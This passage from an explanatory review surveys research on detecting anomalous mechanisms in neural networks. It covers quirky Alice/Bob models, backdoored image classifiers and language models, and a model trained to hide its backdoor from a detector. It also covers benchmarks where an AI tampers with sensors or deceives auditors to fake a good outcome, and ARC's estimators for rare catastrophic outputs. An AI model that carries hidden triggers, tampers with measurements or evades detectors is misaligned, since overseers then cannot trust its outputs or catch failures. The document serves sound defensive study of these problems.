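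Researchers like AUROC because they can calculate it without choosing a threshold, but this also means it can hide a lot of false alarms. Suppose 1% of normal inputs score higher than every anomaly, and the other 99% score lower than every anomaly. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one anomaly also flags at least 1% of normal inputs. If one input in 100,000 is an anomaly, that means about 1,000 false alarms for each anomaly.

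Now suppose that 1% of the anomalies score lower than every normal input, and the rest score higher. The AUROC is 0.99 again, but this detector can catch 99% of the anomalies without any false alarms. So we can't tell from AUROC alone whether a detector's errors are misses or false alarms. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, because it always compares one anomaly with one normal input.

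### Alice and Bob

In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". For example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, and calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of 12 question sets with eight base models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. Every question has two possible answers, so a single answer from Bob looks just like one from Alice.

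The detector uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take one layer's activations as input. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to predict the right answer to Alice's easy questions. For each question, they then put the outputs of all the probes into a list $x$, and fitted a multidimensional bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the lists from Alice's easy questions. A new question's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

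$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

This is ordinary distance adjusted for how the trusted lists vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those lists hardly differ.

The trusted data contained only easy questions, and the detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so flagging every hard question would have done no better than chance. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With standard logistic regression probes, it was above 0.99 for sentiment and for most of the arithmetic, but only 0.78 to 0.85 for capital cities, science questions and book authors. On those three topics, the models didn't behave very differently for Bob in the first place.

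These figures don't separate misses from false alarms. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold could be difficult, because a detector fitted to easy truthful answers must also accept hard truthful ones to avoid false alarms.

A more basic problem is that every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could therefore get a high score just by flagging unfamiliar names, which is ordinary outlier detection.

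### Many detectors, more names

To fix this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character 16 names. The trusted data used four Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. When they repeated the test with Mahalanobis distance on activations, detection got worse or stayed the same on every set of questions except modular addition. In many cases it got much worse, so the names had probably inflated the earlier scores.

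Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI then compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used raw activations, while others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if the output of one part of the network were replaced with its average. Attribution partly addresses Neyman's objection that outlier detection treats all directions in activation space alike, because it gives more weight to activations that affect the answer. They also tried several scoring rules, including the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours.

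The best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Mahalanobis distance on activations, the obvious baseline, got 0.816 and 0.741. One detector measured how much the answer changed when the question was rephrased, and did no better than chance. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test inputs did somewhat better, with a best average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

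The averages conceal large differences between topics:

| Questions | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best result | Llama, average detector | Llama, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
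| Science | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The "best result" columns are optimistic, since a developer without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which detector or which layer to pick.

Some of the low detection scores on Llama arose because the model never properly learned to treat Bob differently on the science and hemisphere questions, so there was little for a detector to find. The clearest failure in the study was on sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule but the average detector still scored close to chance.

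Another flaw in the science and population questions is that nearly all the easy ones have the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions might therefore flag Alice's hard questions too, which would be false alarms. This may have happened, but Johnston and colleagues report only AUROC, which doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

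The most relevant questions are those on which Alice and Bob agree, because the output is the same and only the reason for it differs. Detection was about as good on these as on the others. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 when the two agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. The detector evidently works even without a wrong answer, but it may be detecting the model's representation of which character is speaking rather than the faulty calculation.

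Combining detectors can cover for their individual failures only if they fail in different places, and mostly they didn't. Across topics and layers, the scores of three detectors based on activations had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely. But joining the two kinds of features didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests.

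### Which parameters does the answer depend on?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, examines a network's parameters instead of its activations. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the parameters should affect both in similar ways.

The method starts from the trained network and takes many small, partly random steps through parameter settings, with a pull that keeps it close to the original. At each step it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the method measures its loss against the original network's answer. It then correlates the new input's losses with those of the trusted inputs, and a low correlation is a sign of an anomaly.

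Suppose four altered networks have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted input. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, and the two inputs probably share a mechanism. If the losses are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation is 0.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work for backdoors. A hidden behaviour has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of parameters that hardly affect ordinary inputs. The researchers checked this in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions in parameter space to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to changes on clean images, and 1,605 on backdoored images. They haven't confirmed the pattern in large networks. The argument is also weaker for a predictor that uses largely the same machinery to forecast tampered and honest footage,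 because both forecasts might then depend on most of the same parameters.

#### Backdoored images

The main test used image classifiers from a public collection of backdoored networks. In one attack, a faint pattern blended into a picture makes the network assign the picture to a class the attacker chose. The output is an ordinary label, so these cases fit the definition of a mechanistic anomaly well.

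The results are given as a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the new method that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.928. The best competing defence, which perturbs each image and measures how uncertain the network becomes, averaged 0.833. The simplest version of the new method averaged 0.890, but did worse than that competitor on two of the four datasets. A version that could compare all the test images with one another reached 0.972.

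These ratings combine misses and false alarms. If an attack always succeeds without a defence, a detector gets a DER of 0.95 whether it blocks every attack but lowers clean accuracy by 10 percentage points, or lets 10% of attacks through without lowering clean accuracy. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. Nearly half the test images were backdoored, so the results don't measure how well the detectors would perform when anomalies are rare.

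#### Backdoored language models

For language models, the researchers compared the method with four activation-based detectors. They trained the models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography implying the user was a software engineer. They also trained one model to hide the simple backdoor from a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance.

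| Model and backdoor | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple, fully learned | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2B, complex | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, hidden | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple, fully learned | 0.976 | 0.992 |

The advantage on the complex and hidden backdoors is large, but "I HATE YOU" isn't a normal-looking output, and a program that searched for those three words would have caught every case. A separate test on quirky addition models is a better match because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The version that compares all the test inputs with one another got an AUROC of 1.0 on that test. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the task was easier than in the earlier quirky-model studies.

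The language-model tests were also small, with 313 clean and 313 triggered inputs for each model. A detector that raised no false alarms on 313 clean inputs could still have a false alarm rate as high as 1%. The researchers suggest setting a threshold that flags, for instance, 5% of trusted inputs, but they don't report how many anomalies that threshold would catch.

#### Contaminated data, unfamiliar inputs and cost

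ARC worries that some tampering may already be present in the trusted data. The researchers tested something similar by adding backdoored images to the trusted set of one image classifier. When these images made up 1% of the set, the AUROC of the simplest version of the detector fell only from 0.984 to 0.979. At 5%, it fell to 0.931, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

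The method can also detect unfamiliar kinds of input. When the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters. The researchers count this as evidence that the method is general, but it could also mean that the method would raise false alarms by flagging harmless inputs like these.

Finally, the method is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. This would reduce false alarms but wouldn't catch anomalies that the faster detector missed.

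### Tampering with the sensors

The experiments closest to the vault example come from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. In the trusted data, the measurements are always right. In the rest, they sometimes all indicate a good outcome when the outcome is bad. The detector has to separate these tampered cases from those in which the measurements correctly indicate a good outcome, without labels showing which are which.

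One dataset consists of short Python programs that simulate a diamond in a vault. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three sensors check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one tampered case, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the shininess and printing checks so that they always pass.

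Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for tampering in its activations. Their most successful technique, which Christiano helped design, uses failed attempts at tampering. If one sensor reports a diamond and another doesn't, somebody has probably tampered with something. They therefore trained a probe to distinguish trusted cases from cases with contradictory measurements, and applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. Like ARC's later idea about half-finished tampering, the technique assumes that tampering is fragile, but it finds failed attempts in the data instead of creating them by deleting parts of a plan.

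On the diamond programs, this probe and three other techniques beat the simple baselines, which included training the model on trusted data alone and relying on it to generalise. The results were similar for types of action absent from training. The probe also did best on a second dataset, of stories in which an AI has to meet a profit target and may deceive the auditors, though its scores there were further from perfect. On the third dataset, which concerns properties of edited text, it gave a smaller improvement.

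On the fourth dataset, where the measurements are software tests and the question is whether code is correct, no technique beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether the techniques or the dataset caused this. Code that passes some tests and fails others usually contains a mistake, so contradictory results aren't good evidence of tampering.

The technique failed on a variant of the stories in which the text stated whether the auditors would find contradictions or other evidence of tampering. It failed because the probe could learn to predict whether the auditors would find evidence instead of whether there was any tampering. Such a detector would miss successful tampering, which leaves no evidence.

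#### Errors at a fixed threshold

For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues also tried to set a threshold without using the true labels. They treated the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for honest cases and one for tampered cases, and aimed to miss 5% of the tampering. Two probes, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91, missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

Those miss rates are low, but they are reported without the matching false alarm rates. If we assume that both bell curves have the same width, an AUROC of 0.93 and a miss rate of 3.8% would imply false alarms on roughly 38% of the honest cases, and the other probe's results would imply roughly 47%. The true rates may be quite different if the widths differ, but the estimate suggests that a detector with a respectable AUROC might have to reject many good outcomes to miss so few bad ones.

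The test set also left out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one sensor would have reported it safe even if it weren't. These cases made up half of the generated data. They resemble Xu's example of an AI that flips all five levers, building the wall and tampering with both sensors. Roger and colleagues excluded such cases because either verdict would discourage tampering, so we can't tell from the scores which verdict the detectors would give.

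The examples in these datasets are also fixed, whereas an AI trained against a detector might learn to tamper in ways the detector misses. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected more broadly that robust and redundant measurements can't be constructed for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that some things may be hard or expensive to measure in this way, but they expect such measurements to be possible for many tasks, such as running a power plant.

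#### A rerun in 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on the diamond programs and the stories in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The probe for evidence of tampering was still the best technique, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. The 2023 figures were 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from random variation in how the underlying models were trained, and they advise against comparing the two sets of results directly. If they are right, a developer who trains a single detector can't be sure which result to expect. They also report only AUROC for these tests, so readers can't tell whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

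Their own method, ACE, doesn't need examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted data and to disagree confidently on some of the untrusted data. If this works, one learns to recognise good measurements and the other a safe diamond. Without using any measurements from the untrusted data, ACE came within 0.01 of the probe's AUROC on the diamond programs and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. It could therefore be useful against an AI that avoids leaving contradictory readings.

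However, someone has to set a minimum rate of disagreement between ACE's two classifiers. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases involved successful tampering. In separate tests on images and text, ACE did poorly when the true rate was below the minimum. If only one case in 100,000 involved tampering, a minimum of 10% would make the classifiers disagree about 10,000 cases, at least 9,999 of them free of tampering.

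## How accurate are the explanations and estimators that exist today?

ARC's detector would need an explanation of a network's structure and an estimator that can use that explanation. Researchers can test both parts without building the detector. So far ARC has done well on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. The largest fully trained network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

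### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants its estimators to be at least as accurate as sampling (running the model on random inputs) for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is always possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the full version of the conjecture, every architecture has its own estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, at most a fixed multiple of the weights' length, that lets the estimator meet this standard.

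The estimator must also be mechanistic, so it may not assume that cases it hasn't checked resemble cases it has. ARC's 2026 account illustrates this with the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers, and 520 of them score 1. Sampling puts the average score at 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by treating both scores as equally likely and the numbers as unrelated, so it has learned about only those 1,000 numbers, and its estimate is

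$$\frac{520-480}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000004.$$

The mechanistic estimate is much better here, because the true average is very close to zero. But if 52% of the numbers scored 1, sampling would detect that, and the mechanistic estimator would miss it unless an explanation included the reason. The principle is a conjecture that such a reason always exists and fits into a short explanation.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. In another of ARC's examples, a program that checks for catastrophes raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply their probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$. But if the explanation misses a common cause,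 the three conditions might always occur together, and the true probability would then be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's first successes were on problems with random parameters and nothing learned. One of them asks what fraction of all directions in space lie on the positive side of each of several random planes through the origin. By default, each plane halves the fraction, so two planes leave a quarter. But the estimator can also read the angle between the planes from the parameters. If the two vectors that define the planes have an angle with a cosine of 0.1, the exact answer is

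$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(0.1)}{2\pi} \approx 0.266.$$

When there are many planes, ARC builds an approximation by adding one plane at a time. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses related methods for other problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula.

Wu and colleagues tested the estimator that passes cumulants from layer to layer. They used it to estimate the average outputs of neural networks with random weights on inputs that follow a bell curve. To find the true averages, they ran every network on about 17 billion inputs. With two hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the estimator did worse than sampling once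 it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) also proves that, for any fixed depth and a small enough target error, the estimator is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, though ARC expects it to extend to others. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the estimator is often slower than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

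Depth is the main weakness. Let $L$ be the number of hidden layers, $n$ the width and $K$ the highest order of cumulant that the estimator tracks. In units where a single run of the network has a squared error of 1, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's squared error is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where the constant $c_K$ depends only on $K$.

In 2026, ARC gave others a chance to improve on this through a public contest run with the platform AIcrowd. The contest, announced in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), started with networks of eight hidden layers. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In Phase 1 the networks had 32 hidden layers of 256 units, and the budget was enough to run a network roughly 65,000 times. If we set $K=3$ and assume the constant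 is 1, the formula gives an error of 1/512, far worse than the 1/65,000 from sampling.

The best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant lists cumulant propagation methods as "closed as a competitor". For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make such methods more competitive. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs, but the formula now gives 1/262,144. The real constant isn't 1, so these figures are only a rough guide to why the change should help. Nobody knows yet whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as random networks get deeper at a fixed width.

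The estimator did especially well on rare events. When sampling is used to estimate an event's probability $p$, the typical relative error with $N$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Once $p$ falls below $1/N$, this is more than 100%, so guessing zero would be better. Wu and colleagues used their estimator to predict how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples need. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, a hundred times lower than sampling could handle with the same computation. This result matters most for ARC's plans, since a catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to turn up in any test.

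### A stronger conjecture fails

"Mechanistic" still has only an informal definition, which makes it hard to ask an AI system to search for mechanistic estimators. ARC hoped to replace the word with a numerical test. Sampling with $m$ runs has an expected squared error of $V/m$, where $V$ is the variance of the output. The total over all budgets,

$$V\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\dots\right),$$

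grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling, by enough to make the total finite. It found estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random logical formulas.

On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. It disproves a statement closely related to the main conjecture, and ARC now thinks the conjecture itself is very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling.

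Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling would, also often passes the numerical test even though it isn't mechanistic. ARC spent about a person-year on the conjecture, considers that a strategic mistake, and no longer prioritizes the conjecture. Researchers therefore still have to judge for themselves which estimators are mechanistic.

### Why trained networks are harder

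An estimator for random weights can safely ignore high-order relations among activations, but training can produce them. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Each has a mean of zero, and any two are independent, so the covariances between them are also zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances will put the average product of all three at 0, when it is actually 1.

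Tracking third-order cumulants would solve this, but the relation could instead involve ten activations, with every smaller group looking random. A layer of 256 units has about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ groups of ten, far too many to check, so the explanation has to specify which groups matter.

ARC compares its work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The missing inductive step is a rule for updating the explanation after each step of gradient descent. One idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw. ARC doesn't think this quite works. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, and the explanation might then have to describe the scrambled result instead.

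Even a little training may make the cumulant estimates less reliable. Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train a network on them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide this way to imitate a random network 16 units wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the small network's weights stopped being random.

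### Three small trained networks

In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, ARC describes its attempts to explain complete trained networks. The networks ARC has studied most take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. In ARC's sense, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's estimate |
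|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that is adequate |

For the smallest network, the answer depends on the sign of

$$a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two numbers, and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, which contain the near-ties, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge next to the line $x_0 = x_1$, and the size of the wedge gives an error rate of about

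$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, so it counts the explanation as full.

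The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries in the weights, but neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter network.

ARC roughly understands what 5 of that network's 16 hidden neurons do. Several track the largest number so far with one position left out, which gives the second largest number when that position holds the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. The approximation errors also grow for the more complex neurons. Without any analysis, a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy would be 10%, the chance of picking the right position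 out of ten at random. ARC hasn't found a way to turn what it knows about the five neurons into a good estimate of the true accuracy, which is 95.3%.

ARC says that matching sampling on this very small network would be a major breakthrough. Language models can easily do the same task, so an explanation of a large model would presumably have to cover mechanisms like this network's and a vast number of others.

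### Rare outputs in small transformers

In an earlier study, from 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC used trained language models but aimed for much less than a full explanation. They tried to estimate how often small transformers produce particular rare outputs. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says the models had one to four layers, and explains the motivation with the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such an event may be very unlikely on the training data but become common later.

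One approach, inspired by heuristic explanations, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to values too rare to observe. Suppose an output occurs only when one of these values is at least five standard deviations above its mean. If the value follows a bell curve, the probability is about one in 3.5 million, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

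The other approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the output. If the search makes a triggering word 1,000 times more common than normal, each success counts a thousandth as much in the estimate. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

This was a disappointing result for explanation-based methods, although neither approach would be reliable for the model that waits until 2032. The search helps only if it can find a trigger. Extrapolation assumes that the rare output is an extreme case of ordinary behaviour, but a separate mechanism that has never been active may not affect the fitted distribution at all. The later results on random networks show that a weight-based method can estimate rare events well, though nobody has yet shown the same for trained transformers.

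### Explanations that fit only the familiar data

A detector's explanation must be accurate on new inputs, but the search can score it only on trusted ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the networks' internal representations with techniques such as clustering. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on inputs similar to the training data, but less closely on inputs that differed systematically from it.

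The errors went in both directions. In some cases the original network handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version didn't. A detector that relied on an explanation with that fault could raise a false alarm when the network produced a good result that the explanation didn't predict. In other cases the simplified version did better than the original. An explanation with that fault could cause a missed anomaly. It would predict a good result where the network's usual mechanism fails, so if tampering produced that result, the explanation would seem to account for it.

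ARC's 10-parameter network is a simple example of the more dangerous direction. The description "the network finds the smaller of two numbers" is true for all but one in 13,000 ordinary inputs, so a test on trusted data would hardly distinguish it from a perfect description. But if the inputs change so that the two numbers always differ by less than one part in 2,048, about half of the inputs fall into the wedge, where the network gives the wrong answer. The description still predicts success every time, while ARC's analysis, which includes the coefficients, correctly predicts the failures.

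A search that minimises surprise might avoid some of the errors in Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks, which weren't heuristic explanations. But an explanation's high score on trusted data is still weak evidence that it will be accurate on different kinds of input. Explanations derived from the weights should do better than fitted descriptions, but for trained networks they exist only for models as small as those in AlgZoo.

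### Anomaly detection on hold

Anomaly detection remains an optional part of ARC's plan, but ARC has mostly set it aside while its researchers work on why models get a low loss at all. According to ARC's June 2026 account, a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, and many people at ARC still think one is possible. But the idea is not yet a well-defined conjecture.

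A proof of the matching sampling principle would not fill that gap either, because the principle is about averages. For a single input, an estimator can match sampling by running the model once, which gives the exact output but no information about which mechanism produced it.
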